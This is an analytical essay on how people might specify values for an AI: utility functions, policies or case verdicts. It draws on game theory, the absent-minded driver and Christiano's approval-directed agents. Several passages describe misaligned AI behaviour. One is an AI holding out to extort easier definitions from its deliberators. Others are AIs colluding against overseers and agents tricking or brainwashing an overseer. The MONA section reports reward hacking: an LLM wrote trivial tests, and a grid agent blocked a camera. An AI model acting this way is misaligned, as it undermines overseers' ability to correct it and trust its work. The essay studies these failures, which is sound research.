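If the AI complies, the deliberators do best with the strict definition, which gets them 10 instead of 7. If it holds out, they do best with the easy one, which gets them 3 instead of 0. The AI prefers to comply with a strict definition, for 6 instead of 0, and to hold out under an easy one, for 9 instead of 7. So there are two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither side would gain by departing from alone: a strict definition with compliance, and an easy definition with holding out. (In a third, both sides choose at random, and the deliberators get 5 on average.)

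Suppose the deliberators model the AI and give whichever definition is best for them given the behavior they foresee. An AI that reasons like Nesov's agent will then prove that it gets an easy definition and a score of 9 if it holds out, but a strict definition and a score of 6 if it complies. So it holds out, and the deliberators get a score of 3.

Suppose instead that the deliberators write the strict definition without modeling the AI. The same AI can prove that holding out scores 0 and complying scores 6, so it complies, and the deliberators get 10.

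This AI isn't malicious. It takes its own predictability into account, the same habit that got the medicine to the town in the earlier example. Designers who want an AI to reason that way about the clinics may find it hard to stop it from reasoning that way about the deliberators. They don't have to stop it if the deliberators ignore the AI.

The difference between 3 and 10 comes from the deliberators' refusal to model the AI, not from the generality of the utility function, since they output one in both versions of the game. A verdict on a particular case would be equally protected from the AI's influence if the deliberators could reach it without predicting the AI, but they rarely can. Asking for something general helps only because it makes it easier for them to refuse to model the AI.

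The AI also has to expect the refusal. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *s* that the deliberators will model it, and that they will otherwise give the strict definition. Holding out is then worth 9*s* and complying is worth 6, so it holds out if *s* is more than two-thirds. If it holds out and the deliberators didn't model it, both sides get 0.

*The Commitment Races problem* describes the general danger that agents that choose by consequences want to commit themselves as early as possible, and commitments made too early can end in disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, also worries that several parties could lock in incompatible demands. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, gave much the same advice as Nesov, that an agent should resist acausal influence by not simulating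 the other side until it has committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now hopes only that the solution would stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

The deliberators are in a better position than most parties to such a race, because the AI doesn't know what will score well until it has predicted their definition. This gives the AI a reason to predict them before committing to anything, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

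### Players who can simulate each other

The game above has the same structure as Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Steven Brams (1983) showed in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* that perfect foresight can be a handicap in Chicken. If one driver is known to foresee everything, the other can drive straight on, and the first will foresee this and swerve. Brams found this paradox in Chicken and five others of the 78 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes without ties. Six of 78 is a small share, but real bargaining may take one of these forms more or less often than that.

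The foresight doesn't have to be perfect. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, consider a player who knows that her opponent will predict her choice correctly with probability *p* and act on the prediction. Their method also applies to the game above. If the AI complies, the deliberators give the strict definition when they predict correctly and the easy one when they don't, so complying is worth 6*p* + 7(1 − *p*) to the AI. Holding out is worth 9*p*, which is more than complying is worth when *p* is above 0.7.

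When the deliberators' predictions are right slightly less than 70% of the time, the AI complies and they get about 9.1 on average. Just above 70%, it holds out and their average falls to about 2.1. Even perfect prediction would raise it only to 3. People with only a few hours at a desk might reach 70% accuracy on a question with two possible answers, so limiting the deliberators' computing power would not be enough to protect them.

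Prediction can also help. Brams and Kilgour's main result concerns eight other games in which a good enough predictor lets both players reach a better outcome than they otherwise would. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example where the obstacle is a lack of trust. Alice could let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the company is honest, each side makes $25,000, but the company would make more by stealing her money, so she walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to find out exactly what the AI will do, then in the new equilibrium she does so five times out of six and the company cheats only 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The paper proves that cheap simulation can benefit both players in this way whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only thing preventing cooperation.

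In Chicken, however, where distrust isn't the problem, simulating the other player can hurt the simulator. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* shows that if someone pays the simulator enough to make simulating always worthwhile, the equilibrium that favors the simulator disappears. Simulation can hurt even when it is free and optional. In another of the paper's examples, the simulator gets 2 in the original game's only equilibrium. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the simulator gets 1 because the other player expects to be simulated and chooses accordingly. Simulated people with unlimited computing power are in a similar position, since modeling the AI is almost free for them.

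These results assume that a player who has looked always makes the best reply to what they have seen. The 2023 paper acknowledges that this assumption limits how widely the results apply, and someone defending the choice to model the AI could mainly dispute it. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 discussion that more knowledge should never harm a rational agent, because the agent can always act as it would have acted without it. Such an agent would ignore most threats of this kind, since they are worth making only if the target might give in. If the deliberators were like this, they could study the AI as much as they liked and still return the strict definition. But Yudkowsky had not yet worked out a theory of which threats to ignore, and the deliberators may not be so firm, so it is safer for them not to look if they might give in.

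They might still want to look, to check that the AI is trustworthy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. Alice can now pay $2,000 to learn how likely Bob's robot is to cooperate, but not what it will do on this occasion. Bob realizes that she won't walk away over a 1% risk of theft, so he lowers the robot's rate of cooperation to about 83%, just high enough for her to trust it. At that rate looking is no longer worth the $2,000, so she stops, and they end up where they would be without simulation. The paper proves that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before acting. An AI that has predicted the deliberators' definition has, in effect, seen their move. Looking does help in some games where Alice can choose how far to trust the robot, for instance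 by lending it money under an arrangement that makes theft harder.

So far only one side has simulated the other. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, recount Tennenholtz's theorem that any reachable outcome of such a game is stable for some pair of programs, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. In the game above, that minimum is 3 for the deliberators and 6 for the AI, so (10, 6), (7, 7) and (3, 9) all qualify. Full transparency on both sides would therefore let them avoid (0, 0), but the deliberators could still get anything from 3 to 10.

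Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. Programs that simulate each other are more robust, but they can get stuck simulating each other forever. The usual solution is for each program to act without simulating some small fraction of the time, which eventually ends the chain. Cooper and colleagues extend this method to games with more players and more kinds of agreement. They also show that, without a shared source of random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

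Agreements reached this way can be unfair. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), by the same three authors as the 2023 paper, considers two agents who watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated agents watch a further simulation, and so on, with a small chance at each level that the device refuses to run another. The authors prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. Each agent can then cooperate for fear of what the other will do if it doesn't, but one can also extort the other, for example by demanding to exploit it whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

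Even so, blind deliberators wouldn't necessarily be making a mistake. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if two actions form an equilibrium in the original game, then two programs that ignore each other and always take those actions form an equilibrium in the program game. So if the deliberators always give the strict definition and the AI always complies, neither gains by starting to read the other. But the theorem also applies if the deliberators always give an easy definition and the AI always holds out, so it doesn't determine which equilibrium the two sides will reach. That depends on why the deliberators write what they write.

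Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The more information the programs had about each other, the more they cooperated. The researchers treat this as a warning, because in their application the players are AIs that might collude against the people overseeing them. Language models have already played such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that read an opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it.

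### Defining good values while ignoring what AIs do

Deliberators who define good values for an AI may still consider what it will do, even if they know nothing about it. They know that something will act on their answer, and this can be enough to mislead them. Suppose they choose cautiously, by comparing the worst that could happen under each definition. The worst result is 0 under the strict definition and 3 under the easy one, so they choose the easy one. The AI predicts this and holds out. They also choose the easy definition if they guess that the AI is less than 50% likely to comply. In both cases they get 3 without having modeled this particular AI.

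They therefore have to ignore their guesses about the AI as well as their forecasts. They can do this if they take the question to be "What makes a future good?" and answer it truthfully, but not if they take it to be "Which answer will get us the best future?", because that depends on who will use the answer. Designers who ask for a utility function have to make clear that they mean the first question.

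People can answer much of the first question without knowing anything about AI. They have argued for centuries about how to weigh a long life against a comfortable one, or how much animals matter. But a definition for a powerful AI also must not have loopholes like the one in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. To find such loopholes, the deliberators need to know that a strong optimizer will search for whatever scores highest, including things they never had in mind.

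This sort of knowledge seems safe. Someone drafting a tax law can assume that people will look for loopholes without predicting what any particular taxpayer will do. Similarly, the deliberators can ask what an AI *could* do with each clause of their definition, because the answer doesn't depend on what this AI decides. They can't safely ask what AIs usually do when given a strict definition, because this AI is one of them, and if it reasons as the others do, its decision helps make the answer true.

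Deliberators who don't model the AI can't tell whether it is unwilling or unable to meet a strict definition. An AI might be unable to work out what the definition implies, as with the hashed brain recordings described earlier. One reader of Christiano's proposal worried less that an AI with realistic computing power would do harm than that it would do nothing at all. Suppose the AI has probability *r* of being unable to meet the strict definition. That definition gets the deliberators 10 if the AI meets it and 0 if it can't, so giving it blindly is worth 10(1 − *r*) on average. Deliberators who model the AI get 3 from the easy definition either way, because an AI that could meet the strict one would refuse to. On these invented numbers, blindness is better unless the AI is more than 70% likely to be incapable.

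The deliberators would also have to keep refusing for as long as they reflect, which could be millions of years in Christiano's construction. Both he and Dai expected them to stop refusing at some point. Designers could try to prevent this by hiding from the deliberators that they are simulated, a direction Christiano's 2021 reformulation also takes. Designers could also end the deliberation sooner, which would leave less time for curiosity about the AI but also less time to work out what makes a future good.

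## What does a conditional policy add?

Deliberators who only define a good future leave the AI to work out how to bring it about. With a conditional policy, they work out most of this themselves, and the AI only has to recognize its situation and do what they chose for it.

Each entry in a policy resembles a case verdict, but the deliberators settle all the entries together, before any of the situations arises, so they can consider how one entry affects the rest. In the medicine example, they could tell the AI to divert except during power cuts, knowing that the clinics will prepare for such a policy.

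Good verdicts on each situation produce the best policy if the decision maker always remembers what it has seen and done. Without that memory, a decision maker that judges each situation correctly by ordinary standards can end up with a worse policy than one that plans ahead.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver planning his trip home from a bar. He lives at the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

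Suppose first that the driver can't randomize. If he plans to leave, he will leave at the first exit and get 0, so he plans to continue and get 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, since he always continues, and leaving now seems worth 2. But if he is a driver who leaves, he can't have passed the first exit, so he must be there now and should continue. Neither answer is stable, just as no steady answer could match the contrary person, who says no whenever a yes is predicted.

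If he can randomize, he does better. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit and thinks about it again. Under his plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two-thirds of them, so he believes with probability 0.6 that this is the first. Suppose he chooses one new probability for this exit and for any exit still to come. At the first exit the whole trip is ahead of him, and at the second he gets 4 for leaving and 1 for continuing. He therefore expects

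0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

This is highest when *p* is 1/3. He expects 1.8 from changing his plan and 1.6 from keeping it, so he changes it. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit gets only 1 on average. He has made himself worse off, although he always knew that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed since he left the bar.

The new choice also undermines the belief behind it. A driver who continues only a third of the time rarely reaches the second exit, so he should now be 75% sure that he is at the first, and his best choice becomes 1/2. In general, if he expects to continue with probability *p*, his best choice is 2/3 − *p*/2. Starting from 2/3, his best choice moves to 1/3, 1/2, 5/12 and so on, converging on 4/9. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, this is the only rule he would not want to change on reaching an exit.

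So 4/9 is the only self-consistent answer. Each round of prediction halves the error, so this is the kind of loop that seemed harmless earlier. But continuing with probability 4/9 is worth about 1.19, 11% less than the policy he chose in the bar.

### Does the driver control the other exit?

*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) replies that there is no inconsistency, because the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him and should take his behavior at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3. Leaving now is worth 4 if this is the second exit and 0 if it is the first, or 1.6 on average. Continuing is also worth 1.6 on average, since it is worth 1 at the second exit and 2 at the first, where he still has one chance in three of getting home. He has no reason to prefer either action, so he can keep to his plan.

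Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, asking why a driver who changes his mind now should think he won't do the same at the next exit, when the circumstances will be identical. Milano and Perea (2023) make a similar objection in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. The driver is the same person at both exits and reasons in the same way, so if he changed his choice at one, he would probably change it at the other.

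Milano and Perea themselves conclude that the driver should continue with probability 0.53. They let his belief about where he is vary with the probability he is considering, instead of holding it fixed while he compares options. They also prove that a driver who updates his beliefs as they recommend can't be led into a set of bets sure to lose him money.

A commenter on a blog post about the problem had already found the 0.53, and rejected it because it counts a trip past both exits twice. That objection seems right, because the driver gets home only once. He should count such a trip twice when betting if someone offers him a bet at every exit, since he then wins or loses twice.

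| How the driver chooses | Probability of continuing | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| A policy for the whole trip | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| One probability for both exits, believing 0.6 that this is the first | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a belief that matches his behavior | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Milano and Perea's rule | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Present exit only, taking the other as given | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Under the reply by Aumann and colleagues, the driver keeps the best plan here, but their test can also accept a bad one. Suppose instead that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. A driver who always leaves gets 1. If he considers continuing, he expects to leave at the next exit and get 0, so he keeps leaving. A driver who always continues gets 2, and also has no reason to change. Someone choosing a policy in the bar would compare 1 with 2 and choose to always continue.

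The best plan can also fail the test. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board gives a counterexample by dropping the assumption that the situations divide neatly into groups the driver can't tell apart.

### Consulting the same deliberation again and again

An AI that asks for a verdict on each choice can put its deliberators in the driver's position. The deliberation it forecasts may start from the same point every time, with people who remember no earlier consultation. If two situations produce the same case file, the deliberators can't tell which one they are judging, so their verdict will apply to both. The same could happen if many copies of an AI rely on the same forecast. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a similar interpretation by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organization whose agents share its interests but act on simple instructions.

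One remedy is to include more information in the case file. A driver who keeps count of the exits gets home every time, which gives a result of 4. Similarly, the AI could tell the deliberators how many times it has asked before and what they concluded. Asking for verdicts causes this particular problem only when the file omits relevant information.

When the missing information isn't available, deliberators who give verdicts have to decide how each verdict relates to the others, a question decision theorists still disagree about. Deliberators who choose a policy avoid that question. Nobody in the dispute denies that 2/3 is the best plan from the bar, and Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to it "obviously the normative rule of behavior."

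The policy doesn't have to be chosen before the AI sets out. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory recommends continuing with probability 2/3 even to a driver who first considers the choice at an exit, because it judges plans by how they looked in advance. In a 2009 post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai writes the trip as a small program that runs the driver's decision procedure up to twice, each time with a different random input. The payoff is 0 if the first run returns "exit", 4 if only the second does, and 1 if neither does. The procedure calculates that returning "exit" for a third of all possible inputs gives the highest average payoff, so it does that.

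The calculation never uses the probability of being at the first exit. Dai thinks this makes the theory unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, even though it leads to the right decision.

Deliberators could therefore do just as well with verdicts if they treated each one as a policy for every case that looks the same. The advantage of asking for a policy is that it builds this approach into the question, whereas with verdicts the outcome depends on which decision theory the deliberators favor.

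A policy can lose this advantage if people review it in the middle of a task. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a computer program that calculates the driver's rule at each exit, then lets him replace it with a different rule from then on. If the program returns 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, a driver who maximizes his expected payoff will switch, because switching gives him 1.8 instead of 1.6. An AI that asked its deliberators to confirm their policy each time it used it could talk them out of a good policy in the same way, without telling them anything false. They should review a policy as a whole, from the point of view they had when they wrote it.

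Choosing a policy also doesn't settle how to deal with another agent that is doing the same. In the earlier game, the AI that held out for an easy definition was reasoning about which policy to choose.

### A policy has to fit the AI

The highway's three payoffs are the same for every driver, but continuing with probability 2/3 is the right policy only for a driver who can't tell the exits apart. A driver with a good memory who followed it would average 4/3 instead of 4. So although deliberators can describe a good future without thinking about this AI, they can't write its policy without knowing what it can observe, remember and do. They also need to know the facts about the world that a utility function would leave to the AI, such as how many exits there are.

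This doesn't have to bring back the loop. If the policy is complete and the AI follows it, the AI has no decisions left for anyone to predict. The deliberators need to know its abilities, but they can treat these like the specifications of a car. The AI also has nothing to bargain with, because it isn't trying to raise a score that depends on what they write.

Real policies would rarely be so complete. People would write entries like "if there is an outbreak, develop a vaccine", whose results depend on how the AI carries them out. If the deliberators expect poor work on hard tasks, they may fill the policy with easy ones, which again gives the AI a motive to match their expectations. The loop returns to the extent that the entries leave the AI something to work out.

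### How large a policy becomes

It is very hard to write a policy detailed enough to avoid this. Ten yes-or-no observations can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. At one minute each, the deliberators would need about 17 hours to cover them all. Twenty observations would take about two years, and thirty about 2,000 years. An AI with a camera would make far more than thirty observations in its first second.

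Working through the situations one at a time may not give the best policy, because the value of one choice can depend on another, as the driver's case shows. The deliberators therefore have to compare whole policies. With ten yes-or-no observations and only two possible actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with more than 300 digits.

The people in Christiano's 2012 simulation could do this because they have unlimited time and an unlimited computer. People with a few hours at a desk would have to write rules that each cover many situations. Sometimes this loses nothing, as with the driver, for whom "Continue with probability 2/3" is a complete policy however many exits look alike. But a short rule for a complicated world will cover some cases that the people who wrote it never imagined, so it lacks one of the main advantages of a policy, which is that someone has considered each situation.

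### Do people plan the same choices that they would make?

Even if the deliberators consider every situation, they have to judge each one without being in it. Economists have studied whether this changes people's decisions, because many of their experiments rely on conditional plans. In an ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Under the *direct-response method*, the second player sees the offer and then decides. Under the *strategy method*, they decide in advance how they would respond to each possible offer, and the experimenter applies their decision for the offer actually made.

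*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. In several experiments, people could revise their plans once they knew what had happened, but few did. In an experiment on insurance, 2 of 63 people changed their plans, and 15% did in one on trust.

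The clearest difference was in punishment. All five studies that measured punishment or the rejection of unfair offers found more of it when people responded on the spot. In an experiment of their own, Brandts and Charness let players pay to punish someone who had sent a deceptive message and then acted against them. 56% of players did so on the spot, but only 28% planned to. Brosig and colleagues found an even larger gap in a game where punishment was cheap. 42% of players punished a selfish choice on the spot, and none planned to.

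Clear differences appeared in four of the 13 comparisons in which people planned for at most two situations, and in none of the 16 with three or more. Brandts and Charness draw only a cautious conclusion from so few studies, but the pattern is mildly encouraging for policies that cover more situations.

Later research complicates the finding on punishment. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, collected 63 ultimatum experiments from 31 papers and found that people rejected offers about 20 percentage points more often when they planned their responses in advance than when they decided on the spot. This is the opposite of what the earlier survey suggests. The estimate isn't very secure, because only six of the experiments with planned choices reported acceptance rates, and giving larger experiments more weight reduces the gap to 10 points. But Chen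 and Schonger also ran their own laboratory experiment with 418 people and found a gap of 18 points.

The researchers argue that a plan can matter to someone even if the situation it covers never arises. Someone might feel humiliated by agreeing in advance to accept an insulting offer, even if nobody makes one. When the researchers made the roles sound harsher by calling the proposer a "dictator" and the responder a "subject", the gap grew to 27 points, although the evidence for this increase is weak.

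The largest experiment so far, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), had more than 8,000 participants and used two simple games described in neutral language. Planning did not change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers, but it made them less likely to reward someone who had betrayed them or to reject a fair offer. The researchers interpret this as people making fewer mistakes.

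For simple choices that don't provoke much feeling, people's plans seem to be at least as good a guide to what they want as their decisions on the spot. This is less clear for choices that involve insult or betrayal, where the studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. In all of these experiments, people made decisions about small sums of their own money, and no one had to plan for a thousand situations.

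How people express a plan may matter as much as whether they make one. In an experiment by Blount and Bazerman that Brandts and Charness describe, some people named the smallest share of $10 they would accept, and others said yes or no to specific offers. The first group demanded $4.00 on average, while the second would accept as little as $2.33. Chen and Schonger found a difference in the same direction, but acceptance rates differed by only about four percentage points. So deliberators who shorten a long policy to a few rules could give the AI stricter instructions than they would case by case.

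## Is it easier and safer to judge an action than to define what is good?

People who write policies or utility functions have to imagine situations that may never arise, or put a value on whole worlds. Christiano thinks it is easier and safer to ask people about one action at a time. His Arbital essay *Approval directed agents* describes an approval-directed agent, Arthur, who predicts how his overseer, Hugh, would rate an action from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Because Hugh never has to give the ratings, he can oversee many AIs at once, and Arthur can imagine him thinking about a decision for much longer than would be worthwhile in practice.

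As the medicine shipment example showed, when deliberators judge an AI's actions, their expectations about the AI can influence their reasoning. Christiano's arguments are reasons to accept that. But some of them are arguments for short reflection, or for an AI that doesn't search very hard, and both are also possible when deliberators state general values instead.

### How much do the deliberators have to know?

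People judging a whole future might have to evaluate worlds "as alien to us as we would be to the first farmers." Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* argues that doing so would probably require learning more than humanity yet knows and settling every open question about what kind of society they want. Rating an AI's action well enough to guide the AI only requires knowing what the AI knows.

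In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. Deliberators with the same evidence and as much time to think will rate A higher, so the AI opens A. Deliberators who reflected for a thousand years might find out where the diamond is, but the AI can't foresee what they would find. It expects them to favor A with probability 70%, so it still opens A.

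Too little reflection, though, can lead the AI to a worse choice. If the deliberators miss a clue that the AI has noticed and favor B, the AI will open B and find the diamond only 30% of the time. *Indirect decision theory* therefore says that the deliberation has to be as wise as the AI, but doesn't have to be wiser.

That requirement is easy to meet for a weak AI and very hard to meet for a strong one. Christiano admits that Arthur is limited by the less able of Arthur and Hugh. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves Arthur could have found. To raise this limit, Christiano suggests that Hugh could rate small steps in Arthur's thinking, such as which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these small decisions and Hugh (in Arthur's prediction) thinks hard about each one, the whole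 system could play much better than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, or help define a more capable one. Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" that this would make approval-directed agents about as useful as agents with goals.

The argument also depends on the action being small. Opening a box has few consequences, and if it goes badly, people can rate the next action differently. But if the action is to launch another AI that will run everything from then on, people who rate it are judging a whole future, and they need all the reflection that Christiano hoped to avoid.

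Whether deliberators judge actions is a separate choice from how long they reflect. A post called *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a chess program that can either use the move its network immediately suggests or search through many continuations first. Both methods choose the next move, but searching takes far more computation. Similarly, deliberators could spend a million years judging one action, or an afternoon defining a utility function for a small matter, such as how much worse it is to be thirsty than to drink lemonade.

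Short reflection has a practical advantage: people can actually do it. Christiano would like to have people spend up to a week rating an action, with help from existing AI systems, and then train a new system on the results. He called this "something we could literally build today". Designers could check the AI's predictions against real answers, which is impossible when the prediction is about what people would conclude after a million years. But people could also spend a week writing down principles, and an AI could learn to predict those. So this argument favors short deliberations, whether they produce verdicts or principles.

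### Leaving questions open

Some of Christiano's arguments favor verdicts. Designers who give an AI a utility function also have to choose a decision theory, a way of assigning probabilities, and a way of handling infinite values or tiny chances of enormous ones. An AI that maximizes utility may never correct a bad choice of these, because it judges any correction by its existing theory. With an approval-directed agent, people can leave these questions open. If the best current theory recommends a repugnant action, the overseer will give that action a low rating. The agent can even change how it makes decisions, or who oversees it, if the overseer approves.

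Christiano also expects such an agent to accept correction. He takes an example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers disassembling its user's brain to learn everything it can about what the user wants. An AI trying to discover the right utility function might value that information highly. But an approval-directed agent would reject the plan because the user obviously wouldn't approve of it. It would also switch off when told to, as long as the user would rate that highly, even if it thought it could be more helpful by staying on. Arbital's *Act based agents* adds that the AI needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that people don't approve of being killed.

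An advantage of verdicts is that the deliberators consider the harmful action itself. People who write a utility function have to anticipate that action and give its harm enough weight to outweigh everything the AI could gain from it.

But the deliberators still need some decision theory to rate actions. In the medicine example, deliberators who take the clinics' preparation as given may settle on "wait", which yields 6 instead of 10. Christiano accepts that an AI may have to use provisional answers to such questions, but doubts that a wrong one would do much damage before someone corrected it. That is plausible for mistakes that people notice, but a town that has always had a result of 6 may not notice this one, because it has no record of the 10 it could have had.

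He mentions extortion as a possible exception, because someone might threaten an AI, or even one component inside it, and do irreversible harm before anyone improves the AI's theory of how to respond to threats. He doesn't take this very seriously, but in the earlier game between the AI and the deliberators, the whole difference between 3 and 10 came from how one side responded to the other's stubbornness.

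### Dull agents and hostile agents

Christiano's main safety argument is that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and only glances at actions before rating them, Arthur will do mediocre work, and people will soon notice unless Hugh approves of actions that hide the problem. An AI with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a reason to conceal the mistake and stop people from fixing it.

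One objection is that an approval-directed agent also maximizes a score. IssaRice's wiki page *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several versions of this worry, including that the agent might trick its overseer into giving high ratings. The danger depends heavily on how many actions the AI considers. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful but looks wonderful to Hugh. An AI that considers ten actions has about a 0.01% chance of finding one. An AI that considers a million will find about ten, and will probably take one of them. So careless ratings lead to a dull agent only if the agent considers few actions. Likewise, a flawed utility function does little harm if the AI only compares a few ordinary plans.

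Christiano's reply is to make the agent approval-directed internally as well. Arthur would then choose each step of its thinking because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of searching for ways to fool him. This might work, but the protection would come from changing how the AI searches. Christiano thought the most important open question about the proposal was whether anyone could build such an agent without putting goals inside it.

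Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*. In their post announcing it, they say it draws on Christiano's approval-directed agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to maximize the total reward from its current action and all later ones, so it can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get. MONA instead trains each step using only the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards.

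In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that even a trivial program would pass. Its rewards were high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote much better programs.

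In another experiment, an agent on a small grid could block a camera and then score twice when it should have scored once. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirms from the published data that the agent did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA, it never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. But the overseer had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with a model that had to learn what to approve of, the agent in the best version still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. This resembles the dull failure that Christiano predicted. However, Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may not have had time to learn to cheat.

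These results are good evidence that an AI is safer if its training doesn't reward long plans that the overseer wouldn't understand, but they aren't evidence that people should judge each case separately. Farquhar and colleagues say the approval could come from a formula written beforehand, or from another AI that applies written principles. They also found that cheating can return if the approval depends on actual outcomes, even when the AI only optimizes one step at a time. MONA also can't prevent harm that takes a single step, such as persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

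An overseer can also mistake a good action for a bad one. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low rating, so an AI trained on the overseer's approval wouldn't have learned it.

### Approval from someone who isn't there

In 2026, a safety researcher who regards Christiano's methods for training approval-directed agents as a dead end argued that the idea of such agents might still be worth saving. An AI that cares about what its overseer will say after it has acted has a reason to brainwash the overseer. If it cares instead about what the overseer would say now, it has a reason not to, because the overseer hasn't yet been brainwashed and would object. People seem to do something similar. Someone who is proud of being honest and admires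 a friend who values honesty usually won't trick that friend into thinking well of them, because they can already imagine how appalled the friend would be.

The researcher sees two obstacles. An AI considers far too many plans for a real person to judge, so it needs a learned imitation of the person, which may be wrong in ways that matter. The imitation also has to judge ideas that the person has never heard of. For example, if an AI is inventing new technology and has to decide whether to explore some exotic physical effect, today's overseer has no opinion about it.

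One commenter said that imagined approval gives no feedback, so nothing will correct it if it drifts away from what is good. The commenter suspected that people have the same difficulty, since many of the most able go into mathematics, where others can check their work, rather than philosophy or long-term strategy, where good work is much harder to recognize. The researcher replied that the admired friend is not really a supervisor and need not understand the work. In the researcher's view, it is enough that some people stay honest even when they are sure nobody will find out, because this shows that a mind can work that way. The researcher does not yet have a plan for building such an AI.

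A utility function gives the same protection against brainwashing if the AI judges plans by its current function, because a plan to rewrite that function would usually score badly. In both cases, the AI is safer because its plans can't change the standard it uses to judge them.

### The bridge

So far, a verdict could have been a simple yes or no. Christiano shows why that isn't enough with a bridge that may collapse. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance of collapse, but also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose that crossing safely is worth 1, a collapse is worth −1,000, and taking a detour is worth 0. Crossing is then a terrible gamble, worth

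0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01.

Now suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and the other 0. Crossing is best if the bridge will hold, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, and it crosses. Every rating Hugh would give is correct, and Arthur predicts them all accurately.

This didn't happen with the diamond, because opening the wrong box is equally bad whichever box it is. With the bridge, one mistake wastes a little time and the other is a disaster, but ratings of 0 and 1 don't distinguish between them.

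Christiano suggests two remedies. Hugh can rate actions according to what Arthur knew, so that crossing gets a low rating even if the bridge holds. Or he can make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result is. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values above become 0 for a collapse, 1 for a safe crossing, and 1,000/1,001 (about 0.999) for the detour.

| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour | Arthur's choice |
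|---|---|---|---|
| Best action 1, other action 0, knowing whether the bridge will hold | 0.99 | 0.01 | Cross |
| Best action 1, other action 0, given what Arthur knows | 0 | 1 | Detour |
| In proportion to how good the result is | 0.99 | 0.999 | Detour |

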